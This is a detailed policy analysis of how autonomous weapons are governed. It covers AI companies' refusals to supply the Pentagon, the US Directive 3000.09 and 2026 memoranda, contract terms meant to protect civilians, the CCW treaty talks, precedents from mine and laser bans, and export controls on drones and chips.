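A refusal works best when the buyer has few alternatives. Ukraine could choose among six companies that had just passed its test of last-mile autonomy, so one company's withdrawal would hardly matter. Claude was harder to replace. The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after its talks with the company had collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites. But Anthropic's leverage was limited because OpenAI and others were willing to sell.

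If companies agreed to refuse, the buyer would have fewer possible suppliers. Suppose each company able to supply a product has an 80% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. With one such company, the buyer fails to get the product 80% of the time. With three companies this falls to 51%, and with six to 26%. In practice, the companies' decisions affect each other. Each refusal makes the order more valuable to the remaining companies, since the last willing seller can charge the most. A public promise by several companies to refuse can discourage them from accepting the order, because the first to break it would look bad.

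Competitors also risk breaking American antitrust law if they agree not to supply a customer. In 1990, the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the government raised their fees, even though the lawyers saw their refusal partly as a political protest. A joint refusal to supply autonomous weapons would not be a demand for more money, so a court might treat it differently. Companies that independently announce similar limits run less risk.

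The buyer can also make refusal expensive. An imaginary company with revenue of $1 billion a year might get $20 million of it from the Pentagon and $400 million from the Pentagon's other suppliers. If the company refused and lost only the Pentagon contract, its revenue would fall by 2%. If the Pentagon could also forbid its suppliers to deal with the company, as Hegseth tried to do, the loss could reach 42%. Few boards would accept that risk to prevent a use of their product if a competitor would then supply a substitute.

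Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the $200 million agreement was worth. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government's lawyers described the designation under the first law much more narrowly than Hegseth had, saying it would not stop defence contractors from using Claude for their other work. Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to ban all business with Anthropic. If that finding stands, refusal will cost companies much less, though the appeals ruling still lets the Pentagon exclude them from all its work.

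A supplier's refusal can also disrupt the buyer and its contractors. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, and trade associations told the court that contractors had terminated contracts and would have to redesign products. This disruption may make officials more careful next time. It may also lead them to avoid any supplier that sets conditions, which would reward companies that set none.

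### Should companies decide at all?

Hegseth objected mainly on democratic grounds. He accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, and argued that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide the fate of the armed forces. Voters cannot remove Amodei, and his view of what is safe might be wrong. A company could use such a veto to block an operation that most people supported.

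Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies. A seller can say in advance what its product may not be used for without making such a decision, because the buyer can reject the terms and go elsewhere. The Pentagon did so, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Executives who favour more autonomy also influence policy without being elected, as Palmer Luckey does through Project Meridian.

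The reply is weaker when the company keeps control after the sale. In 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink satellite coverage near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. He was deciding whether a particular wartime operation could go ahead, and Ukraine had no equivalent service to turn to. Anthropic had no such control. However, Michael says that in December 2025 its leaders proposed that the Pentagon phone them for permission whenever it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. That arrangement would have been closer to a veto, and Michael had good reason to reject it.

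The objection also grows stronger when fewer companies can supply the same product. If ten companies sell similar models and one refuses, the government can buy from another, so the refusal prevents very little. If only one company can supply what the military needs, its refusal could prevent a great deal, and its executives would be making a choice that voters would expect their government to make.

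## What can national law and purchasing rules require?

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, rather than a law. It covers how the US military designs, tests, approves and uses these weapons. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress, and in June 2026 the president told the Pentagon to do so.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

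The directive sets conditions that autonomous weapons must meet and specifies who must approve them, but it does not ban them. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that handled the 2023 revision, told reporters at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

The central condition in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", which need not include approving each target. It also requires the armed services to test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request more input from the operator. Trained operators must have clear ways to switch the weapon's functions on and off.

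Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before operational use. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A major change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review, as does turning an ordinary weapon into an autonomous one. An update that let a last-mile drone choose its own targets would therefore need senior approval, even if the hardware stayed the same.

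Four groups of weapons are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The two defensive exemptions cover only weapons that attack equipment. A supervised gun that shoots down drones over a base can skip the review, but one that selects people climbing the base's fence as targets must go through it.

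The directive has important gaps. It binds the Defense Department, but not the CIA or the border agencies. It covers only weapons, which probably excludes most decision-support software. Its definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so a unit could try a weapon for months before the second review. A company that develops a drone with its own money may face no review until the design is finished. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need.

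Even without a waiver, the Pentagon may not have enough staff to apply its rules well. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The division that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage, but Directive 3000.09 relies on the same responsible-AI policy.

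### The memoranda of 2026

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) issued under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that the strategy "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment.

That reading is probably wrong. The memo's section on "responsible AI", quoted by Defense One (2026), rejects AI models with ideological "tuning". The memo also contains the "any lawful use" demand that Anthropic refused. Neither provision amends Directive 3000.09, and the president still treated the directive as current policy five months later.

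The memo did make the directive easier to get around. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes a new Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Directive 3000.09 does not come from a statute, so the board could arguably waive the tests it requires. No such waiver is publicly known.

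In April, without telling the public, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes a possible shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It does not approve any weapon. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The Phalanx gun does select and strike targets by itself, so the second claim can be true only if "AI" excludes older software.

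The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The update must respect the chain of command and fit a policy of faster AI adoption. The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action, but it does not mention human judgment over the use of force. It holds commanders accountable mainly for protecting Americans' free speech, privacy and civil liberties, and that passage does not mention foreigners whom a weapon might hit by mistake.

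The deadline was 3 September. As of early December, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version of the directive, although the Pentagon could have finished a revision and kept it private, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) warned that the update could radically change American policy.

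Outside experts have suggested less drastic changes. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further, proposing to treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as itself a weapon system. That could close one of the directive's largest gaps, because targeting software such as Maven might then have to pass weapons tests even if people carried out the strikes.

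Officials can also weaken a review without changing the directive, by making it faster or by making refusal harder. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September on weapons that shoot down drones. Under the memo, lawyers should review such a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. One service must accept another's safety review of the same system and use unless something important has changed. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. If approving a request takes less work and attracts less attention than rejecting it, officials will probably approve more of the doubtful ones. The memo does not change the rules on using the weapons. Avoiding duplicate tests is also sensible if the new site resembles the old one.

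### What Congress has considered

A law could set limits that the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, tried to put limits on military AI into law, but her colleagues rejected them. The Senate committee's text for the 2027 defence bill instead favours "maximizing" the use of AI, with commanders responsible for how their forces use it. That responsibility gives commanders a reason to be careful, but it does not require anyone to look at a target before the weapon strikes.

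Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. The group bases the number on research into how quickly people understand a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. It reports that people understand almost nothing useful in under about three seconds, and that extra time helps most up to about seven.

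At only five seconds per target, one officer could approve 720 targets an hour, four times as many as at the 20 seconds an Israeli officer described. The group itself argues that human control means little when the whole engagement lasts ten seconds or less, as it did when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003. It defends five seconds as a bare minimum that cannot guarantee good judgment. A law would also have to require a person to approve the target. Otherwise, a drone with no radio link could comply by finding a lorry, waiting five seconds and attacking.

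The second Patriot accident in that war shows how a human approval step can fail. After the Tornado was lost, the US Army kept launchers on standby so that a person would have to act before they fired. A tactical director later ordered launchers made ready, intending only to prepare them, but the system attacked automatically. He either did not know it would or forgot under pressure. A requirement for human approval works only if the operator knows which action counts as approval.

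The group's other proposal might therefore achieve more. Before awarding a contract, the Pentagon would have to obtain a document listing the software's training data, its known failures, and the places and tasks for which it is unsuitable. A commander could then learn, before using a drone in a Ukrainian winter, that its training data included no images of snow.

Congress does not appear to have finished the defence bill by early December. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support for the planned Autonomous Warfare Command is uncertain. The committee's wording becomes law only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it. But the Pentagon does not intend to wait. The command's planners wrote in a memo obtained by Vincent that if Congress does not legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available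 authorities as necessary".

### Responsibility for an earlier decision

Horowitz, a political scientist, argues that autonomy moves human responsibility to an earlier decision. Older weapons offer some support for this. A crew that fires a homing missile cannot approve what the missile does in its last few seconds, but the person who decided to fire is still responsible. Similarly, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon would be responsible for knowing how it behaves and judging that the area is suitable. Directive 3000.09 is compatible with this view because it does not specify when a person must exercise judgment.

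The main objection is that the commander may not be able to foresee the actual target. Suppose a commander correctly believes that only military lorries are using a road, and that there is a 1% chance each hour that an aid convoy will start using it. The chance that the belief becomes false while the weapon is active is about 0.2% over ten minutes and 21% over 24 hours.

The commander must also predict how the software will behave in a new place. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maven's image recognition was initially trained mostly on pictures of Afghanistan and was of little use for following refugees in Ukraine in 2022 until developers added satellite images of Ukraine. A commander cannot sensibly take responsibility for an error that even the developers did not expect.

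Moving the decision earlier can also leave nobody to punish. Under international criminal law, a person is generally guilty of attacking civilians only if they meant to do so or knew that it would happen. A commander who reasonably expected only military lorries did neither. Even if the army calls the commander responsible, courts may not convict anyone for the attack on the convoy.

Horowitz's view is much more convincing when the commander's decision is narrow. Ordering an hour-long attack on a small area that someone has just observed is fairly similar to firing a missile, but ordering a week-long search of a province is not. The directive nevertheless sets no maximum time or area.

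### France's narrow ban

France has renounced fully autonomous lethal weapons, which its defence ministry's ethics committee defined in 2021 as weapons that could change their own operating rules and act without any assessment by the military command. France has given up little, because no army has much reason to want such a weapon.

The committee accepted "partially autonomous" weapons, which a commander may assign to identify and engage targets within limits of time and space. Many of these would be autonomous weapons under the American definition. A drone that searches a fixed area for tanks could therefore be acceptable under both policies, even though only France has a ban. But the French approach commits commanders to setting limits and keeping track of the situation, which a future American directive might not do.

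### What a buyer can put in a contract

A defence ministry can also change companies' incentives through its contracts, without waiting for new legislation. The June memorandum uses contracts to protect the government from its suppliers. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or alter it without the government's approval. The table lists five contract terms that could protect civilians.

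| Contract term | Who bears the cost | Does it exist? | How an army could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control built into the weapon | The company at first, then the buyer through a higher price and slower attacks | Partly, through Directive 3000.09 | Change the software after delivery, or count activation as approval |
| Independent testing | The ministry, and companies that have to wait | Partly, in the United States and Ukraine | Choose easy conditions, or call combat use an experiment |
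| Recorded engagements | The army and the company | Partly, in Ukraine, where units submit video to earn points | Classify the records, or never examine them |
| Liability for wrongful strikes | The company and its insurer, then the buyer through the price | Rarely, because American law protects both company and army | Declare the strike lawful, or promise to pay the company's damages |
| Payment for avoided civilian harm | Taxpayers | No known example for autonomous weapons | Investigate fewer strikes |

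A contract term on human control works best if a tester can check it. "Appropriate human judgment" is too vague to test. The contract could instead require that the weapon stay inactive until a named person has entered an area, a time limit and a target profile, and that it disarm itself when the time runs out. This would cost little to program. The bigger drawback is that a weapon set to disarm after an hour will miss a tank that arrives ten minutes later, so commanders would press for longer limits.

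Testing for rare errors is expensive. To be 95% confident that a weapon picks a wrong object less than once in 1,000 attacks, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without an error. If each trial destroyed a $1,000 drone, this would cost $3 million, or $30 per drone for an order of 100,000. Testers can run many of the trials on recorded video, which is cheaper but less realistic. The Pentagon already has an operational test office independent of the services buying the weapons, but Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025.

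Before launch, the army can easily store the software version, the settings and the name of the person who activated the weapon. A record of what the drone's sensors detected is harder to obtain if the drone has no radio link. The Pentagon already requires similar records for AI-assisted programming. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 2026, teams must record which models and major datasets they used, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. An equivalent rule for targeting software would let investigators work out whether a bad strike came from the software, its settings or the commander's choice of area.

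Liability would make a company pay some of the external cost of its weapons. If a drone wrongly destroys a civilian vehicle once in 10,000 sorties and the contract charges $1 million each time, the expected charge is $100 per sortie. A competitor that halves the error rate saves $50 per sortie and can offer a lower price. Few companies now face such a charge. In a 1988 case about a Marine helicopter, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. American law also bars most claims against the government over combat or harm abroad. Congress has allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on voluntary payments to civilian victims, but the Pentagon has used little of that money.

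A bonus for avoided harm would reward a company for doing better than the contract's minimum, but avoided deaths are hard to count. A contract could set an expected number of wrongful strikes and pay for each one below it. But if the expected number is four, a weapon that is no safer than expected will still cause two or fewer about 24% of the time, earning the company a bonus by luck. If the expected number is 40, a result of 20 or fewer would almost certainly mean the weapon is safer, but by then it may have wrongly hit 20 homes or vehicles. The company would also earn more when investigators found fewer victims, so the ministry would have to pay someone independent of both the company and the army to look for them.

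## Could a treaty or export controls slow the spread?

A purchasing contract binds only the ministry and the company that sign it, so a rival army can keep buying weapons without such terms. A treaty could commit many armies to the same limits, and export controls could keep parts and finished weapons from armies that refuse those limits. Governments have used both against earlier weapons with some success, although a mine or a missile is much easier to recognise than software.

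### What the ICRC proposes

Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. A drone that kept learning after launch would probably fall into the second group, because it might change its own target profile.

The ICRC would allow the remaining autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Users would have to limit the area, duration and scale of each use, and avoid places where civilians are present. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time. The table gives the most likely result for five weapons.

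| Weapon | Under the ICRC's proposal | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun on a warship | Allowed | It fires briefly at missiles, with a crew supervising |
| Drone that finishes an attack on a lorry its pilot marked | Not covered | A person selected the target |
| Drone that searches a stretch of front for tanks | Allowed within limits | Tanks are military by nature, but someone must supervise the drone |
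| Drone that picks out propane tanks in a city | Prohibited | The tanks are not military by nature, and civilians are nearby |
| Border gun that fires at people without approval | Banned | It targets people |

Supervision would be the hardest condition for armies to meet. An army that buys tank-hunting drones because jamming cuts its radio links cannot supervise them by radio, so a strict rule would remove much of the reason to buy them. The ICRC describes a combination of limits, which leaves room for a softer rule. Negotiators might, for example, let an unsupervised drone search a small area for ten minutes if someone had just checked that area for civilians.

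Oddly, the ban on targeting people would also mean that a drone could destroy a troop carrier with ten soldiers inside but could not attack the same soldiers once they got out. The ICRC draws the line there because a sensor can recognise a troop carrier but not a soldier's intention to surrender. An army facing infantry on foot would still see the ban as a serious loss.

States have agreed on much less. The CCW's expert group adopted its text by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The text calls for responsible human command, appropriate limits on targets, time and area, and a way to stop the weapon where feasible, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the conference documents. Under the text, responsibility also cannot pass to a machine. The ICRC complained that the group had only restated general principles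 of the laws of war, and that the final text left out a ban on unpredictable weapons despite wide support for one.

### Where governments stand

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol at once. In a working paper of 13 November 2026, they asked for 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year's meeting of CCW parties. They argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements in negotiations instead of repeating the same discussion.

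The United States had proposed a non-binding document nine days earlier, arguing that states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. The United States also said that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

The American argument about speed is weaker than it looks, because the United States wanted until the end of 2029 to produce a first version of its document. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in October 1995, took effect in July 1998. If a new protocol were finished in late 2027 and took equally long to take effect, it would apply from the middle of 2030, about six months after the American document.

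Russia also opposes binding rules, according to Khaama Press. Its UN ambassador has said Russia sees no reason for further limits on military AI, as 72news' *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports. In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat who acknowledged in 2023 that many delegations put human control first, but said Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

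China has intermittently supported some kind of ban. In 2018, it told the CCW's experts that its concern was with weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, that kill indiscriminately, and that can learn to exceed human expectations. Like the French ban on weapons that rewrite their own rules, a ban on such weapons would require an army to give up almost nothing. It would not cover a drone that hunted tanks for an hour and then switched itself off.

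Ukraine's position is less clear. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its digital minister, told the Associated Press in 2023 that fully autonomous drones were a logical and inevitable next step. President Volodymyr Zelensky told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the world urgently needed rules for AI in weapons. Ukraine can consistently want both the drones and the rules, because it would benefit from rules that also bound Russia but would suffer from rules that bound only itself.

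On 29 October 2026, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. In 2023, the committee had approved a milder resolution, which mainly asked for states' views and a report, by 164 to 5, according to UN records. Support has barely changed even though the request is more demanding. But the United States supported the 2023 resolution, and its switch to opposition matters more to the weapons market than dozens of votes from states that buy few drones.

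The full Assembly usually votes about a month after the committee. In 2025, the committee voted 156 to 5 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025), and the Assembly voted 164 to 6 on 1 December (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). The Assembly was voting on disarmament again by 3 December 2026, when it adopted a resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons (Jiji Press, *U.N. Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*), but it does not appear to have voted on autonomous weapons by then. The autonomous weapons resolution would not be binding even if adopted.

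### What the Geneva conference decided

The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November 2026. Its final document gives the expert group two more years to write an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it will be binding. The instrument is supposed to set out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement those laws. In 2028, the experts will report to the CCW's parties and recommend a legal form, including whether to adopt the text as a binding protocol. The table compares the decision with the proposals, as 日本時事新聞 summarises them.

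| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | Binding protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | Binding protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

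In its decision, the conference settled on the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some news reports made the result sound stronger than it was. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), for example, says that states agreed to open formal negotiations.

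Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement". She told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", A News reports. But the decision fell well short of what Secretary-General António Guterres had sought. He had wanted states to finish a treaty by the end of 2026, and had urged the conference to move towards "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026).

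Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Human Rights Watch complained that the result omitted the steps needed to adopt new rules. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

The new mandate goes modestly further than the old one. It requires the experts to write the instrument itself, whereas the old mandate, as quoted in CCW (2025), asked only for "a set of elements of an instrument". The experts still need consensus, so the states that kept the word "negotiate" out of the mandate can also block the word "protocol" in the recommendation. Halfway through the conference, 98 states backed a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as the main opponents. Ten days of meetings cost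 about $349,000, so money isn't the obstacle to faster work.

The major powers might not support a voluntary agreement either. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a voluntary plan for responsible military AI in 2024. Hiebert reports that only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the next one, and that the United States, China, Russia and Israel declined.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, in a forum where no single state has a veto. Canada led such talks on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions after the CCW failed to agree on bans. The resulting treaties were much stricter than anything the CCW would have produced, but the largest military powers did not join.

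### How would a treaty change the market?

A treaty would reduce sales in the states that joined it. Its effect on the price other states pay would depend on how much of a weapon's cost is development. Suppose a missile costs $1 billion to develop and its maker sells 10,000. Development adds $100,000 to the price of each missile, or $200,000 if a treaty halves sales. For targeting software that costs $500,000 to develop and goes into 100,000 drones, halving sales raises the development cost per drone from $5 to $10. Even if sales fell by 90%, it would be only $50. Losing buyers could therefore end a missile programme, but it would hardly affect the price of cheap targeting software.

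A treaty would probably have more effect by restricting finance. It would give banks and funds a shared definition of what to exclude, and governments could write that definition into law. Belgium and Ireland, among others, have banned certain investments in cluster munitions. A large company that earns 2% of its revenue from a banned weapon would have good reason to drop the product to keep access to European capital, but a start-up that sells mainly to the Pentagon and raises its money in California would have much less.

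A treaty can also make a weapon shameful to use, even for governments that haven't joined it. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but it stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992 and hardly used them for three decades. Stigma is attractive because it needs no enforcement, but it can weaken quickly, as it did when the United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024.

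### Mines, cluster munitions and lasers

Landmines are the closest precedent, because an anti-personnel mine is a simple autonomous weapon that targets people. More than 160 states joined the 1997 treaty that banned them. These states have destroyed over 55 million stored mines, and legal trade has almost ended. More than 50 states once made anti-personnel mines, and the Landmine Monitor, a research project run by campaigners, now lists about a dozen producers. Russia, China, India and the United States stayed out, so the treaty did not change the policy of the biggest armies.

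It has since lost members where the threat of invasion is greatest. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February, and all five border Russia. In July 2025, Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not provide for suspension or let a state leave during a war. These governments accepted the ban when they felt fairly safe and changed their minds when they thought they might need the weapon.

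A ban on target-selecting software is more fragile than a ban on a physical weapon, even if both have the same wording and members. A state that leaves the landmine treaty after destroying its stocks has to buy new mines or build a production line, which takes months or years. After leaving a software ban, a state could load the software onto drones it already owned, perhaps within days. Its neighbours would have little time to respond, so they might quietly keep their own copies ready.

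The 2008 convention on cluster munitions bans weapons that scatter many small bomblets, some of which lie unexploded for years. Its members finished destroying their declared stocks in 2023. But Russia and Ukraine, which had not joined, have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine. Lithuania left the convention in March 2025.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. Negotiators therefore treated a sensor that finds its own target as a reason to allow a weapon, because it would leave fewer unexploded bomblets. Manufacturers may make a similar case for autonomous drones, and sometimes they may be right.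 An inspector can check some of the exemption's conditions by counting and weighing the submunitions, but software that recognises tanks has nothing comparable to count or weigh.

The ban on blinding lasers is the only one of the three that came out of the CCW's consensus system. States adopted it in 1995, before any army relied on the weapon, though a Chinese company was already offering one for sale. By May 2026 it had 111 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, and none is known to have left.

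The ban on blinding lasers is a partial model for a software ban because it restricts lasers by purpose. Armies gave up only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and kept those used for measuring distance and guiding bombs. States could likewise keep target-recognition software for surveillance and ban its use for firing at people. But giving up blinding lasers barely weakened armies, because they had other ways to stop a soldier. By contrast, Ukraine and Russia are testing weapons that choose their own targets because they expect these weapons to work where others fail.

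### What export controls cover

Export controls don't need the buyer's agreement, so they could in principle reach states that would never sign a treaty. The two main export-control agreements predate cheap drones. Neither is legally binding, and each member issues its own export licences.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which began in 1987 and has 35 members, sorts missiles and drones mainly by range and payload. Members are supposed to refuse almost all exports of systems that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Systems that fly that far with a lighter load face looser controls. Russia's Shahed drones, which Iran designed, fall into this second group, and Iran is not a member. An attack drone with a range of 20 kilometres falls outside both groups, regardless of how it selects its targets.

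Commercial interests have led a member of the regime to loosen its own controls. In 2020, the United States decided to treat large drones that fly slower than 800 km/h as if they were in the regime's less restricted category. American manufacturers had complained for years that they were losing sales to China, which is not a member.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement founded in 1996, has 42 members. Its weapons list includes drones designed for military use, whatever their range, and military equipment for recognising and tracking targets, so a finished targeting module for an attack drone would probably need a licence. Its list of civilian goods includes drones that can fly for an hour beyond the operator's sight, but most consumer cameras and small computers fall below its thresholds. The arrangement exempts software in the public domain, so anyone may share an open-source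 program that recognises lorries.

China and Israel, which both export drones, are outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia is a member, and members must agree unanimously to change the export control lists. Adding autonomous targeting would therefore require the consent of Russia, which opposes new limits on military AI.

### Chips that anyone can buy

American law already bans the sale of Nvidia's Jetson boards to Russia, and Nvidia stopped selling there in 2022. But the boards were found in the drones that flew to Zaporizhzhia, so the ban alone has not stopped Russia from getting them.

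A board typically passes from the manufacturer to a distributor, a shop, and then a customer, who may be a student or a robotics company. If that customer sells it to a trader in a country without the same sanctions, the trader can send it to Russia. A serial number can identify the distributor and perhaps the shop, but no one has to record the later sales. Large orders attract attention, but buyers can divide them. Ten thousand boards at $249 each cost about $2.5 million. If 100 front companies split the purchase equally, each would order $24,900 worth, about what a university laboratory might spend.

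Controls can still make the boards more expensive. By the break-even rule for guidance modules, a $249 board on a $1,000 drone pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by about a quarter, for example from 20% to 25%. If smugglers charge three times the retail price, the hit rate must rise by about three quarters, from 20% to 35%. The higher price would deter a buyer who expected a small improvement, but not one who believed the higher claims. It may also push buyers towards a weaker board or a Chinese substitute.

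*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that American policy has concentrated on the wrong hardware. The "mirage" is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into building it. American export rules have therefore focused on the most powerful chips, which companies use to train large language models. But according to the paper, Ukraine's forces use models with only millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about a thousandth of the size of the smallest language models. These run on Jetson boards roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip. The paper also cites *Zhousidun*, a Chinese dataset for training software to find radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers, which requires good images much more than a large data centre.

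Gupta and Reddie's economic argument is that controls with no clear purpose are easy to bargain away. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued rules limiting exports of advanced chips and AI models. Within four months it announced it would withdraw them, citing the burden on industry and harm to diplomacy. In December 2025, the Trump administration allowed sales of H200-class chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie say officials had never defined the "weaponization" they wanted to prevent, so nobody had to show that the sales would not contribute to it, and the debate turned to competitiveness.

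They are persuasive about small targeting models. Controls on large chips still have a purpose, because they also aim to slow China's work on language models and cyberattacks, for which computing power matters more. Even a clear definition might not have kept the rules in place, since a government that wants the revenue can accept a well-defined risk.

They propose regulating what systems can do, and measuring it with regularly updated tests of data, algorithms and computing power. This would be difficult because they define weaponization to include an "objective immediate capability" to cause harm or materially help someone cause it, and a program that counts lorries on a motorway has much of the ability a drone needs to find lorries. A regulator would have to decide whether to control the traffic counter. Doing so would burden thousands of harmless users, and the model might already be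 free to download.

### Selling the whole weapon

Export controls can fail even for finished weapons, which should be easier to control than chips because they have few makers and no civilian buyers. One example is the Kargu-2, a small attack drone made by the Turkish state-linked company STM. A UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported in 2021 that forces allied with the country's internationally recognised government had used such drones against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel said the drones had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

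The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone or selected its own target, though many newspapers took the incident as the first killing by an autonomous weapon. A drone without a data link may be flying at something an operator marked earlier. STM's chief executive said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. But his company had advertised the drone's autonomous abilities, so he had reasons to stress autonomy to customers and human control to critics. The dispute is unlikely to be settled without the drone's records.

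The export itself is less doubtful. The panel found that the transfer to Libya broke the embargo, which binds every UN member. Turkey also belongs to the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the Kargu-2 falls far below the MTCR's range and payload limits, and the Wassenaar Arrangement leaves the licensing decision to Turkey. The Turkish government was backing one side in the war, so the authority that was supposed to restrain the exporter also wanted the export to go ahead.

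Drone makers in middle-sized countries also need foreign customers. Baykar, Turkey's best-known drone company, says it earns most of its revenue abroad. A government that refuses export licences makes its own army's drones more expensive, because the company must spread its development costs over fewer sales.

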